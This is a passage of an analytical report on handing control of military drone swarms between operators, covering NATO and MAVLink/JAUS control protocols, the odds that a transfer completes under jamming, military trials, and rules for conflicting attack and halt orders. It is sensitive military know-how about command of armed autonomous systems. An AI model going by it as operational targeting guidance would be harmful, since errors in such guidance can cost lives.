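|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly, or pass it on | Receive data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone | Receive data directly |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | Do level 2 and control the payload |
| 4 | Control and monitor the drone, except during launch and recovery | Do level 3 and control the drone |
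| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | Do level 4 and control launch and recovery |

The payload is whatever the drone carries for its mission, which under NATO's definition includes both sensors and weapons. Because the levels are independent, one station can fly the drone at level 4 while another operates its camera or weapon at level 3.

This makes "you have control" ambiguous during a handover. If the sergeant passes on the flight controls but keeps the camera, the second operator may fly the drone away from what the sergeant is watching. Stating the level number may not clear this up. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, NATO's companion guide treats level 5 as level 4 plus launch and recovery, which is closer to the old ladder. Two crews who learned different versions could disagree about what level 5 includes, so naming the functions (flight, camera,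 weapon) would be safer.

Edition 3 also lets a station hold levels 3, 4 and 5 for monitoring only. A crew preparing to take over could start by monitoring at level 4, which corresponds to the first step of the handover, and add control later. GlobalSpec lists a newer version of the standard, dated 5 April 2017.

Under STANAG 4586, a station can request control, release control, or override the current holder. Requests and releases fit the normal sequence. An override skips the third step, because the drone changes holder without the old one's agreement. This is useful if the first crew has been hit or their station has stopped working, but it is also the easiest way to surprise a crew that is still busy with the drone. Commanders therefore need priority rules, set in advance, for who may override whom.

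A handover requires more than a shared standard. NATO states that compliance "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability, because the agreement does not cover how skilled the operators must be or how forces will organise the work. At levels 3 to 5, a unit other than the drone's own may operate it, as in the battalion's loan to the infantry company, and someone has to plan for that.

The equipment needs preparation as well. For level 2 and above, the station's radio terminal has to be compatible with the drone's. Many drones also need software called a "vehicle specific module" to translate between the standard's messages and their own. When a force introduces a new type of drone, it may have to install and test such a module in every control station. A crew that discovers a missing module during a mission is unlikely to fix the problem in time. In a swarm of three drone types, a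 station with modules for two of them could take over only part of the swarm.

### How MAVLink passes control

MAVLink's standard message set has long included a simple exchange for transferring control. According to MAVLink's documentation, a station sends a request to take or release control, and the drone accepts or refuses. A refusal can indicate that another station already controls the drone, but it does not identify that station, and the exchange includes no way to ask that station to give up control.

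A newer design adds both. MAVLink's *Dialect*, a list of messages still under development, describes the design in detail but warns developers not to use it in production systems yet. The description is good evidence of how engineers think a handover should work, but not of how well it works in the field.

In the new design, the drone broadcasts its control status about once a second, and again whenever the station in control changes. The message gives the number of the main station in control, or zero if there is none, and shows whether another station may take over without asking. Any station in range, including those not involved in the handover, can therefore check which station is in control. The broadcast does not identify the people using the stations.

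A drone grants a station's request for control at once if no station holds control or if the current holder has allowed takeovers, and it then broadcasts the change. Otherwise, it rejects the request and forwards it to the holder's station, which can release control, allow a takeover or do neither. If the holder allows a takeover, the requesting station has ten seconds to ask again. After that, the holder's station withdraws the permission, and the requesting operator has to start over.

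In the sergeant's case, the second vehicle might request a drone at 1:00:00. The drone rejects the request but forwards it, and a message appears on the sergeant's screen. The sergeant allows the takeover at 1:00:06. The second vehicle asks again at 1:00:09, and the drone grants control. If the second vehicle had not asked again by 1:00:16, the sergeant would have kept the drone.

Asking twice lets the drone grant or reject each request immediately, so it never has to store a half-finished transfer while two people decide. Without the ten-second limit, a permission that the sergeant gave at 1:00 and then forgot could still let another station take the drone at 1:30.

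MAVLink leaves the two pilots to coordinate a safe handover "offline", meaning outside the protocol. Davidsastresas (2025), a developer who added the handover design to the control-station program QGroundControl, points out that the design assumes cooperating operators who are in contact with one another and is not intended to provide security.

Stations without control can still request data from the drone, such as its position, which the monitoring step requires. The drone should reject only orders from them that would change what it does.

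Several stations can also share one drone. All of them can send most kinds of orders, but only the main station can steer the drone by hand, since two people cannot do that at once. This mode otherwise resembles the shared pool. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) describes a version for QGroundControl in which secondary stations can send commands and whole missions but cannot use the joystick. The developers tested it with four stations in simulation.

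That update also fixed a fault in the handover. The earlier software showed the holder that somebody wanted the drone, but never sent the drone an acknowledgement of the request. The fault would have been easy to miss in a casual test, because the holder could see and answer the request while the drone was still waiting for the acknowledgement.

Developers have not settled the design. In *development.xml*, a proposal to adopt the messages in the ArduPilot autopilot project, peterbarker was "not sure the messages are fit for purpose". One concern was that only one station at a time should be able to send a drone a continuous stream of position orders. That would extend the rule about manual steering, because two streams of positions could pull a drone back and forth as badly as two joysticks.

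### One transfer per drone or one for the group

A MAVLink control request goes to one drone at a time. To take over 24 drones, the second station has to make 24 requests, and if the drones require permission, the first station receives 24 messages. An operator who took two seconds to answer each message would need 48 seconds. The first permissions would expire in that time unless the second station promptly asked again. Software could let the first operator approve all the requests with one click, but the drones would still switch individually.

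Transferring each drone separately lets an operator hand over three drones and keep the rest. A faulty radio on one drone does not delay the transfer of the others, and both crews can see which drones have been transferred.

The drawback is that during every handover, even when nothing goes wrong, some drones follow the new operator while others still follow the old one. If the new operator orders a search to the north while half the swarm is still working on the old operator's search to the south, the drones may try to combine two incompatible plans. The simplest precaution is for neither operator to give the swarm a new task until the last drone has switched.

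A group transfer is meant to pass control of all the drones to a new station in one step, which is easiest in a swarm whose lead drone relays every order. The other drones still need to be notified of the change, because if the lead crashes, its replacement must take orders from the new station and not the old one.

Under MAVLink, one component inside a single drone, normally the autopilot, determines which station has control and broadcasts this. The camera and any other onboard computers receive the broadcast and update their own records to match. A component that misses one broadcast can correct its record from the next, a second later. A swarm could use the same arrangement, with the lead drone in place of the autopilot, although radio links between drones are much less reliable than wires inside one.

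A group transfer also needs an agreed list of members. If two drones are away investigating a valley when one operator hands over the swarm to another, both operators should know whether the transfer includes them.

### The odds of a complete handover

Small failure rates add up quickly when every drone has to switch stations. If each transfer works 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all *n* drones transfer is 0.99ⁿ. For 24 drones this is about 79 per cent, so in roughly one handover in five, at least one drone fails to transfer.

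With one retry, a drone stays behind only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The chance that all 24 transfer rises to 0.9999²⁴, or about 99.8 per cent.

| Drones in the swarm | All transfer at the first attempt | All transfer after one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0% | 99.97% |
| 12 | 88.6% | 99.88% |
| 24 | 78.6% | 99.76% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.00% |

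The 99 per cent figure is assumed for the example. Without retries, each drone in a swarm of 24 would need to transfer successfully 99.96 per cent of the time for the whole swarm to transfer in 99 handovers out of 100. Building a retry into the software is probably much easier than building a radio that reliable.

Most of the failures are manageable. Some drones fail to transfer in 21 per cent of handovers, but in 19 per cent it is only one drone, and the two operators can deal with that if they notice it. A display that shows "handover complete" after only 23 of the 24 drones have confirmed would hide the remaining drone and do more harm than the failure itself.

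### Why jamming changes the calculation

Jamming breaks the independence assumption because one jammer can block many drones at once and can still block them when they retry a few seconds later. Hills can also block every drone behind them, and a broken antenna at the new station can cause the same repeated failures across many drones.

If a jammer blocks all 24 drones in one handover out of a hundred, and every transfer works in the other 99, each drone still transfers 99 per cent of the time. The whole swarm also transfers 99 per cent of the time, instead of the 79 per cent expected if drones failed independently. An immediate retry would raise the figure to 99.8 per cent if failures were independent, but here it doesn't help because the jammer is still blocking every drone. A handover that fails for every drone is a nuisance, but it leaves the swarm with one commander.

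Jamming that reaches only part of the swarm is more dangerous than independent failures. Suppose that in one handover out of a hundred, a jammer blocks eight of the 24 drones for several minutes, while independent failures continue as before. About 1.2 per cent of handovers then remain incomplete even after a retry, five times as many as without the jammer. Most of these leave around sixteen drones with the new station, while eight still recognise the old one, which may be unable to reach them either. Two operators can look after one straggler by hand, but they would have to manage eight as a second swarm.

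Retrying a handover request under jamming is still worthwhile if something changes first, but much less likely to help otherwise. The swarm can fly out of the jammed area, or the station can send the request through a relay drone on the other side of a hill.

### Keeping the swarm under one commander

The best protection is to check that every drone is ready before any switches. The new station first contacts all 24, and each reports that it can receive the station's messages and is prepared to change holder. The order to switch goes out only after all the reports have arrived. If eight drones don't reply, the old station keeps the whole swarm and the crews try again later. Databases use a similar method, called two-phase commit, when a payment must change both accounts or neither.

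The check turns many of the failures in the example into delays. But a crew whose station is about to lose contact or come under fire may not have time for a delay, so the two operators should agree beforehand how long they are willing to wait.

Checking first cannot eliminate the risk. Jamming may begin just after the last drone has reported ready, and some drones may miss the order to switch. Confirmations can also be lost, so that a drone has switched but the new station has no record of it. Sending more messages makes this less likely but can never rule it out, because the last message might always be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

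The drones can help repair a split because they also communicate with one another. If handovers are numbered in order, a drone that missed handover 7 can receive the update from a neighbour and switch to the new holder. Without numbers, two neighbours with different holders on record could not determine which record was out of date. The method fails if the jammer also cuts the drones off from each other, and the isolated drones then depend on whatever rules they carry for a failed transfer.

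For an armed swarm, it would also be sensible to begin no new attacks between the order to switch and the last confirmation, because during those seconds neither operator can be sure how many drones will obey an order to stop. The drawback is that a target could escape during the pause.

Operators don't always have to wait until the whole swarm is ready to transfer. If 22 drones are ready and two are not, the operators can agree to transfer the 22 and leave the other two with the first station. The swarm then has two commanders, but each knows which drones they have, as in an ordinary division by subgroup.

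## Have armed forces passed control of drones between units in practice?

Armed forces have passed control of drones between units, but almost always one drone at a time. The largest transfer in these trials involved three big aircraft that don't appear to have coordinated with one another, so they were not a swarm. In the swarm trials with 50 or more vehicles, one small crew seems to have kept control throughout.

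The evidence comes from real flights, but much of it is press releases from the companies and armed services that ran the trials, which had good reason to publicise what worked. The trials took place in the United States and Britain, and the operational practice comes from the United States and Ukraine, so none of it shows how China organises its swarms.

| Trial | What changed hands | From | To |
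|---|---|---|---|
| DATUM, UK, announced February 2023 | One small quadcopter | A helicopter crew | A second helicopter crew |
| US Air Force Special Operations Command, December 2023 | Three MQ-9 Reapers | Three ground stations | One workstation, and later back again |
| QinetiQ jet trial, UK, announced April 2024 | One jet drone | Launch range in the Hebrides | A crewed jet |
| US Marine Corps, May 2026 | One small attack drone | Troops on the ground | Operators in a helicopter |

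### One drone at a time

The most routine handovers involve the MQ-9 Reaper, a large US surveillance and strike drone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, airmen near the runway usually launch and land a Reaper, while operators in a distant ground station fly the mission, so control is normally handed over twice per flight. This gives the US Air Force plenty of practice in handing over a strike drone, but at planned moments near an airfield rather than during an attack.

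Newer software may make even these handovers unnecessary. In July 2023, student operators in New Mexico launched, flew and landed two Reapers at another base entirely by satellite.

Handover between two airborne crews is less common. QinetiQ (2023), a British defence company, announced that two Royal Navy helicopter crews had exchanged control of a drone in flight during its DATUM trial, and called this a European first. Shephard Media's *Royal Navy helicopter crews transfer control of UAS in European first* identifies the drone as one small quadcopter, although the phrase "multi-platform mission" in QinetiQ's announcement might suggest a group of drones.

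The crews belonged to a squadron that tests new equipment, and QinetiQ gave them only a short training programme. They carried off-the-shelf tablets and radios aboard and used an app on the tablets. That may be the trial's most useful result, because it suggests a helicopter can become a control station without a refit. QinetiQ also ran the same mission in simulation and planned to compare the two sets of data. Its announcement mentions no weapons and includes no measurements.

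A later QinetiQ trial used faster aircraft. A crewed jet took off from Boscombe Down in southern England and gained control of a Banshee jet drone launched from the Hebrides, according to a company release carried by Joint Forces News (2024). Janes (2024) reports that only one Banshee in what QinetiQ described as a swarm was live and the others were digital. Digital drones are useful for testing software and an operator's workload, but they can't test for radio failures because they have no radios.

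The US Marine Corps test is the closest of these to the sergeant's situation, because a ground unit passed an attack drone to a crew elsewhere. On 13 May 2026, troops from a reconnaissance battalion in California launched a Neros Archer, a small drone whose pilot steers it by video. They then transferred control to operators in a UH-1Y Venom helicopter orbiting miles away, according to the Marines' own account, *H-1s Become Drone Control Platforms* (Jenig, 2026). A control station has a longer radio range when it flies higher, because hills and buildings block less of the signal.

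The account leaves some doubt about what the Marines tested. Jenig quotes a helicopter pilot who said the main objective was to drop a drone from a moving helicopter and then steer it from the back of the aircraft. The pilot's remarks don't mention a handover. Di Felice (2026), in *Marines test helicopters as launch and control platform for FPV drones*, concludes that the Marines probably ran two separate tests, which the release presents as one. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*, also reports the handover but cites the same release.

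The pilot called the drop "non-kinetic", which suggests that the drone carried no live warhead. Jenig does not explain whether the drone held its position while the two pilots switched or the new pilot took control while it was moving.

### Three Reapers and a plan for a swarm

On 6 December 2023, a two-person crew from US Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC) flew three Reapers from one workstation for about 30 minutes. General Atomics (2024), which makes the Reaper, reports that three ground stations passed the aircraft to the workstation and later took them back. The crew changed where the aircraft circled and made them climb and descend to simulate a surveillance mission. Neither account mentions the use of weapons.

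Of the public trials, this one comes closest to handing over a group, but it looks more like three ordinary handovers to the same workstation. Each Reaper had its own ground station, and an AFSOC officer, Major Lindsay Scott, referred to the crew "gaining each aircraft". The Reapers didn't depend on one another, so a delay in transferring the third would not have disrupted the first two, whereas a similar delay might disrupt a swarm that is searching an area together.

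Six days later, AFSOC launched two small Altius-600 drones from a Reaper, with an extra crew member to control them. Scott said that demonstrations in summer 2024 would aim to "transfer control to a ground party". The Khyber Mail reported that Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, AFSOC's commander, outlined a more ambitious version at a conference. Several Reapers would launch a small number of drones, and the crew would then hand the swarm to other US forces on land or at sea.

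That would be a true swarm handover, but AFSOC does not seem to have announced that it took place. The demonstration may have been delayed, or AFSOC may have kept the results secret.

### How much a successful trial proves

The accounts of DATUM, the Marine test and the Reaper flights leave out most of what another force would need to repeat the transfers, including how long a transfer took, how many attempts failed, and whether the first station stayed connected until the second had control. They also omit who had engagement authority before and after the transfer, perhaps because nobody was going to fire a weapon.

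The most important omission is the number of attempted transfers, because a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. Suppose that the three Reapers changed hands six times, three in each direction, and that every transfer worked at the first attempt. A system that worked only 61 per cent of the time would still produce six successes in a row about one time in twenty. The flights are therefore decent evidence that the system is not very poor, but it could still be mediocre.

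A force would need 299 successful transfers in a row to show, with the same confidence, that transfers work at least 99 per cent of the time. Handing over a whole swarm of 24 drones thirteen times could provide enough transfers, but the force would have to repeat the test in different places and under jamming.

### Who commanded the large swarms

In August 2015, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft at once for almost 9 minutes and 45 seconds. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) reports that two people managed the aircraft. A "swarm operator" ordered group behaviours, and a "swarm monitor" watched their health. The aircraft carried cameras, and the paper mentions no weapons.

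The researchers considered dividing the swarm into subgroups of five to ten aircraft, each commanded by one operator. They rejected this because a bigger swarm would need more operators. In their earlier flights with conventional control screens, fatigue and the strain of switching between aircraft had limited them to five or six.

In the 2015 flight, two people with separate functions managed 50 aircraft. They shared command only to a limited extent. One gave the group orders while the other mostly watched, so they had little opportunity to contradict each other. Hunsaker (2015), in *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight*, reports that the aircraft flew as two groups of 25, so each group could have had its own operator. The researchers did not fly that arrangement with the new software, so the flight does not show that dividing the work by function is better.

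One aircraft left the swarm's control during the flight. It behaved abnormally, so the team took it out of the formation manually, landed it and launched a replacement. Every aircraft carried a separate radio-control receiver for emergencies, which would allow a pilot to take over one aircraft without disturbing the other 49.

In the radio measurements, aircraft received far fewer messages from the other group of 25 than from their own. If drones have to relay notice of a handover to their neighbours, it might reach one group well before the other.

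The biggest swarms flew in OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. At its final experiment, in November 2021, two contractor teams sent air and ground robots into a mock town at Fort Campbell. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one Northrop Grumman operator commanded 174 robots. A Raytheon operator commanded 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. Northrop's robots used Bluetooth transmitters in place of weapons and other payloads, and printed markers represented enemies and bombs.

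The phrase "one operator" omits much of Northrop's crew, which also included a commander who planned the mission, an engineer who monitored the robots and the network, and a field operations officer with eight or nine support staff. The operator could ask the engineer to command individual robots, so in practice two people could give orders. The operator directed groups, and the engineer dealt with problem robots.

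The teams also used the title "swarm commander" for different jobs. Northrop's swarm commander sent no orders to the robots. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) explains that Raytheon's sent orders through a virtual reality headset. A log that recorded only the title would not show whether that person could move a drone.

Julie Adams found that the workload of Raytheon's swarm commanders often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The commanders still completed their missions. A second operator might help most during those minutes, but the first would then have the least time to explain the situation.

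Even with a second operator, Northrop's swarm would still have relied on a single planning program. Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could command the robots if the program failed, and they planned to run it on the robots themselves.

OFFSET also tested engineers who knew the systems well, while soldiers mostly watched. *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) reports that the organisers planned to train a soldier to command the swarm at a later Army experiment.

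### Did OFFSET's two teams command a swarm jointly?

Armed forces have probably not passed control of drones between units in practice, although the wording of one DARPA announcement leaves the possibility open. *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) lists "combined collaborative operations" with both teams' equipment, totalling more than 300 platforms. It does not explain who gave the orders or whether either team's operator could direct the other's robots.

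The two teams' separate demonstrations involved 174 and 130 physical robots, or 304 in total, so DARPA may have added the two numbers. Before the event, Janes reported that each company would test its own technology, and Brown and Adams write that Raytheon's team had its own designated shifts.

The teams also used different radio networks. Raytheon's robots communicated through a mobile phone base station, while Northrop's formed a network in which robots could relay messages to one another. An operator who wanted to command both swarms would have needed software to connect the two systems. The teams probably shared the town, and perhaps some information, while each commanded its own robots, though a short joint run is possible.

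### Trials between allies

The best public hint that one country's operators have controlled another's drones comes from a trial by AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Each country contributed several drones to the trial, which was part of Project Convergence, a US-hosted exercise. In August 2024, the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reported a "seamless exchange of data and control" between the three countries' technologies.

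The announcement doesn't define "control". One country's operator may have flown another's drone, pointed its camera or only sent it a new search area. The drones were meant to help a human operator "locate, disable and destroy" ground targets, but it is unclear whether anyone fired a live weapon.

Other AUKUS trials focused on sharing software and information. At the first, in April 2023, the partners exchanged AI models and ran them on one another's drones, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). An American drone could therefore identify targets with its allies' software while its own crew kept control.

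In 2026, the three AUKUS countries held a three-week swarm experiment on Salisbury Plain in England. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports that operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that each country's server passed information to the others and that the countries took turns flying missions. Taking turns does not require a handover, because each country can land its drones before the next begins.

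Before a swarm could act, the partners also had to agree on rules for what it was allowed to do. An international handover would need the same kind of agreement, because a drone might otherwise pass from a crew whose rules permit an attack to one whose rules forbid it, or the reverse.

In a trial announced in January 2026, a Royal Navy Wildcat helicopter crew used live information from two small drones and some ground sensors to target a moving vehicle. The Royal Navy (2026) said its helicopters had "taken charge" of drones in flight, but the crew's part was level 1 or 2 on NATO's scale, which does not include control. Janes (2026) names a separate operator for each drone.

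### Group control in Ukraine

Ukraine has gone further in everyday use, but its latest official account is about one operator with several cargo drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and steers by hand only in the last few minutes of the mission.

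The ministry reports that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system. It does not give the number of deliveries, drones or operators, so some of the increase may have come from extra equipment or staff.

A second operator would most likely take over in those last few minutes, because one person cannot guide in three drones by hand if they arrive together. Staggered launches help to space out the arrivals, but a soldier near the destination could also take control of each drone as it approached. The ministry describes no such handover. If crews did add one, they would still transfer one drone at a time while the first operator controlled the rest.

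## What happens when two operators give conflicting orders?

When two operators give the same drone conflicting orders, a rule in its software usually decides which order it follows. Programmers wrote that rule long before the mission, and the operators may not know it. There seems to be no public account of such a conflict over an armed swarm, so the evidence comes from technical standards for single vehicles, simulated and laboratory robots, and procedures for crewed aircraft that attack close to friendly troops.

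### Four kinds of conflict

Suppose two operators in separate vehicles each control six of the infantry company's twelve borrowed drones. They can get in each other's way in at least four ways:

- **Two orders to one drone.** The western operator sends a drone north, and the eastern operator tries to send it south.
- **Two claims on one target.** Both send a drone to attack the same rocket launcher, or one wants to destroy it while the other wants to see who comes back to it.
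- **Two uses for the same drones.** Both need the only three drones with thermal cameras.
- **Orders that don't fit together.** The western operator recalls two drones to change their batteries, unaware that they are relaying the radio signal for three of the eastern operator's drones.

A drone's software can detect when two operators send it conflicting orders, because it receives both. In the other cases, each drone may receive a single order that is valid on its own. The conflict is then between the operators' plans, and a rule about which station controls which drone won't reveal it.

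### One exclusive holder

Letting only one operator control each drone at a time settles any conflict over that drone. In MAVLink's new design, the drone sends a rejection with the reason that the sender is not in control, so the second operator learns immediately why the order failed.

However, the person who notices a problem may not be the one with control. A drone user in peterbarker's ArduPilot discussion described flying two drones, with a pilot at a separate laptop watching each. The second laptop could not control the drone its pilot was watching, so in an emergency the other pilot had to select that drone and take control of it before responding.

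The QGroundControl update that Davidsastresas proposed in June 2026 relaxes the rule for everything except manual steering, so secondary stations can still send missions. Another developer in the ArduPilot discussion, lthall, warned that missions are only partly safe to share because uploads from different stations may conflict.

In MAVLink, a newly uploaded mission replaces the old one. A secondary station could therefore upload a new route while the primary operator is steering by hand, and the drone might fly that route when the primary operator switches back to automatic flight. The operators have to agree by voice on who plans the route.

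Setup mistakes can also let in the wrong station. The update requests control for a continuous range of station numbers, so a crew that lists stations 200 and 254 also admits the 53 numbers between them. The program warns the crew about this. The program also sends joystick movements whenever no station has control, so two operators could steer an unclaimed drone at the same time. In late November 2026, QGroundControl's *What's New* did not list the update among the changes since the last stable release.

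### Ranked authority

JAUS, the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, is a set of standard messages best known for its use in ground robots. SAE International's *AS5710A JAUS Core Service Set* describes its access-control service as managing "preemptable exclusive control", meaning that one station has control until a higher-ranked station takes over.

Each station has an authority code, which OpenJAUS's *RequestControl* (2019), part of an online reference for developers, defines as a single byte. It can therefore range from 0 to 255. The robot also has a default code, which acts as a minimum. OpenJAUS's *AccessControl* sets out what happens when a station asks for control:

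1. If no station has control, the robot accepts any station whose code is at least the default.
2. If another station has control, the newcomer needs a strictly higher code. The robot refuses an equal or lower one for "insufficient authority".
3. When a higher code wins, the robot notifies the old holder that it has lost control.

Suppose the two vehicles both have code 100 and brigade headquarters has code 200. Neither vehicle can take a drone from the other, so whichever asked first keeps it. Brigade can take any drone immediately, without anyone's agreement. If brigade makes a ten-second correction and forgets to release the drone, the vehicles can't get it back until brigade's control times out.

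Rank is also a poor guide to who is right. An officer at brigade headquarters may be working from a map that is five minutes old, while the operator in the vehicle is watching live video. Giving priority to the senior operator works best when that operator is likely to know more, or when somebody must decide quickly and either choice is tolerable.

OpenJAUS's *Core_v1_1ServiceSet* is ambiguous about whether a station with higher authority must take control before giving an order. It states that the robot ignores commands from stations without control "unless from a client with higher authority". Read literally, this would let brigade send one order without first taking control, and an investigator relying on a log of which station held control could then attribute that order to the wrong station.

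### The latest order wins

Some systems follow the newest order. In the automatic-takeover mode of *Multi GCS protocol*, control goes to whoever requested it last. Nothing in that mode prevents the previous holder from taking it back a second later.

peterbarker describes a minor version of the resulting tug-of-war. If two stations each check how often a drone sends data and correct the rate when it is wrong, they can undo each other's settings indefinitely. The pairs in Patel and Pinciroli's building task also worked under a newest-order rule, but a robot that pushes a box the wrong way can push it back.

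The rule that a drone follows the latest order it receives works worse for a swarm than for a single drone, because orders may reach different drones in a different sequence. If one operator orders a search to the north and the other orders a search to the south a tenth of a second later, relay delays could leave seven drones heading south and five heading north. Time stamps would let all the drones settle on the same order, provided that the stations' clocks agree.

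Davidsastresas lists a possible addition to QGroundControl that would automatically give an operator control when they move a joystick far enough. This would be quick in an emergency, but an operator could also take control by bumping the joystick. The ArduPilot discussion includes a warning from drone crane operations that users must not take control by accident. For an armed drone, requiring a deliberate button press would be safer.

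### Separate holders for flight and payload

Like NATO's standard, MAVLink's design lets different stations control a drone's flight and payload. A camera or other component can have its own controlling station if it supports this. If no station controls the component directly, control falls to the station that controls the drone.

In the ArduPilot discussion, lthall proposed going further by letting a primary operator assign a risky payload to one named station, open a low-risk one such as a camera to any authorised station, and revoke either permission at any time. Other developers liked the idea but worried that it would delay a simpler design that already worked.

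Dividing the controls between a pilot and a camera operator prevents two people from pointing one camera in different directions, though the pilot can still fly the camera away from its subject. The division makes little sense for a one-way attack drone, which destroys its target by flying into it, because steering the drone also aims the weapon.

### Asking a person to decide

A human arbiter can settle disputes that depend on the purpose of the mission, such as whether to destroy the launcher or keep watching it, but reaching that person and explaining the problem takes time.

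*Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* (Grosh and Goodrich, 2020) compared an arbiter with a rule that the first claim wins. The four operators were computer programs, each managing a separate swarm. The swarms had to settle on the best of eight sites, and a site that two swarms chose counted only once.

In the flat team, each operator claimed the best free site it knew of and told the others one at a time. When two claims clashed, the earlier one stood. In the hierarchy, everyone reported to a leader, who gave each of the best sites to the nearest free operator.

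The hierarchy almost always found the best combination of known sites, even when each message took 45 per cent of the coordination period to arrive. Its success fell sharply at longer delays, probably mostly because a report has to reach the leader and an assignment has to come back within the same period. Once each message takes more than half the period, no assignment can arrive in time. Flat teams declined more gradually, to a plateau where they succeeded at best 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

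Grosh and Goodrich conclude that flat teams work better than hierarchies when communications are poor, but their results support this only weakly. When messages were slow, flat teams did slightly better than hierarchies or about the same, and most differences at particular settings were not statistically significant. The hierarchy had a clearer lead when communications were moderately good.

Real operators can also negotiate. *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) presents a system in which an operator who needs more robots sends a request, and robots move across only if the other operator accepts. This avoids a fight over the same robots, but if the other operator refuses and both tasks are urgent, somebody still has to decide who gets them.

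For an armed swarm, a sensible rule would be to ask the commander when there is time and otherwise let the first claim stand. The operator who claimed first may not have the nearest drone, but a slightly inefficient choice that both operators recognise is better than a conflict between two good ones.

### Several leaders steering one flock

In some swarms, the operator steers one or more leader drones and the rest adjust to their neighbours. *Human Control of Robotic Swarms* lists this among the ways a person can influence a swarm. If two operators each steer a different leader, neither commands the other's drone. A system that uses exclusive control or ranked authority therefore detects no conflict, even if the leaders fly in opposite directions.

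What the flock does depends on how the followers combine what they sense.

The swarm may average the two orders. If one leader flies north, the other flies east at the same speed, and both have equal influence, the followers head north-east. If they average speed as well as direction, they also slow to 71 per cent of the leaders' speed. In general, if the leaders' headings differ by an angle θ, the followers' speed is cos(θ/2) times the leaders' speed, so at 180 degrees the followers stop. Averaging can also be dangerous when each order is safe on its own. If one operator steers left around a tower and the other steers right, the average course runs straight into it.

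The flock may instead follow one leader, for example because more drones are near it or the software gives it more weight. The other operator then sees their own leader flying off alone and may not understand why.

Conflicting orders may also split the flock, because drones often respond only to neighbours within a certain range. If that range is 50 metres, two leader drones that start together and fly at right angles, each at 10 metres per second, stop affecting each other directly after about three and a half seconds. Drones between them may hold the group together for longer.

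Miyauchi treats a leader's limited range as an advantage when several people share a swarm, because it keeps the operators from interfering with one another. That is reasonable if they want separate subgroups, but operators who want one flock should agree on a single person to steer it.

The second operator can still control a different aspect of the swarm's movement, which gives the two operators less reason to issue conflicting orders. Miyauchi describes a 2017 experiment by Nagavalli and colleagues in which one person steered a leader and another controlled how the followers behaved. Five robots reached their goal faster this way than with a single operator.

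### One operator attacks and another calls a halt

At 2:10:00 the western operator, with the brigade officer's approval, orders a drone to attack the rocket launcher. The drone is 800 metres away and flies at 20 metres per second, so it will hit at 2:10:40. At 2:10:25 the eastern operator's camera shows two people carrying a stretcher past the launcher. The eastern operator orders the attacking drone to halt when it is 300 metres and 15 seconds from the launcher.

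| Rule | What happens to the halt |
|---|---|
| One exclusive holder | The drone rejects it, and the eastern operator has 15 seconds to persuade the western one by radio |
| Ranked authority | It works only if the eastern station has the higher code |
| Latest order wins | The drone breaks off, but attacks again if the western operator repeats the order |
| Separate flight and payload holders | It works only if the eastern operator holds a function that can stop the attack |
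| Human arbiter | The drone keeps going until the arbiter answers |
| Anyone may stop, one person may start | The drone breaks off, and the western operator cannot restart the attack alone |

The last rule looks best here because a needless halt wastes perhaps a minute, while a needless strike may kill two stretcher-bearers.

JAUS already has a similar asymmetry for single robots. In OpenJAUS's *Management*, only the station in control can pause, resume, reset or shut down a robot, but the emergency message does not require the sender to be in control. Active-IST's *JAUS::SetEmergency Class Reference*, which documents a software library for the standard, states that a robot must enter its emergency state when it receives this message. The standard defines only one emergency code for the message, "STOP".

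For a flying weapon, a halt order has to mean something like "break off, climb and circle", because a drone that switches off its motors falls, while a ground robot can stop where it is.

The way JAUS ends an emergency would also need changing. The robot keeps a list of the stations that raised the alarm, and apparently only a station on that list can clear it. If an enemy destroyed the eastern vehicle just after it ordered the halt, no other station could lift the halt by the normal route. Once every emergency is clear, the robot returns to its ready or standby state, according to Active-IST's *JAUS::ClearEmergency Class Reference*. In the ready state, it might resume its old task. Lifting a halt on an attack should only make a new attack order possible, and the officer with engagement authority should approve the strike again before anyone gives that order.

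### When a halt is the mistake

The rule is much harder to defend when friendly troops depend on the attack. Suppose the swarm is keeping an enemy machine gun from firing while a platoon crosses a street. A distant operator mistakes the platoon for civilians and halts every drone. The gun starts firing again, and the needless halt may kill as many people as a needless strike would.

Let *p* be the chance that a halt is justified, *H* the harm from a wrongful strike and *D* the harm from interrupting a proper one. Obeying the halt does less harm on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means *p* is greater than *D*/(*H* + *D*). If an interruption is a tenth as harmful as a wrongful strike, drones should obey a halt that has more than a 9 per cent chance of being right. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. Nobody can calculate this in 15 seconds, but a commander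 can judge before the mission which case it more closely resembles.

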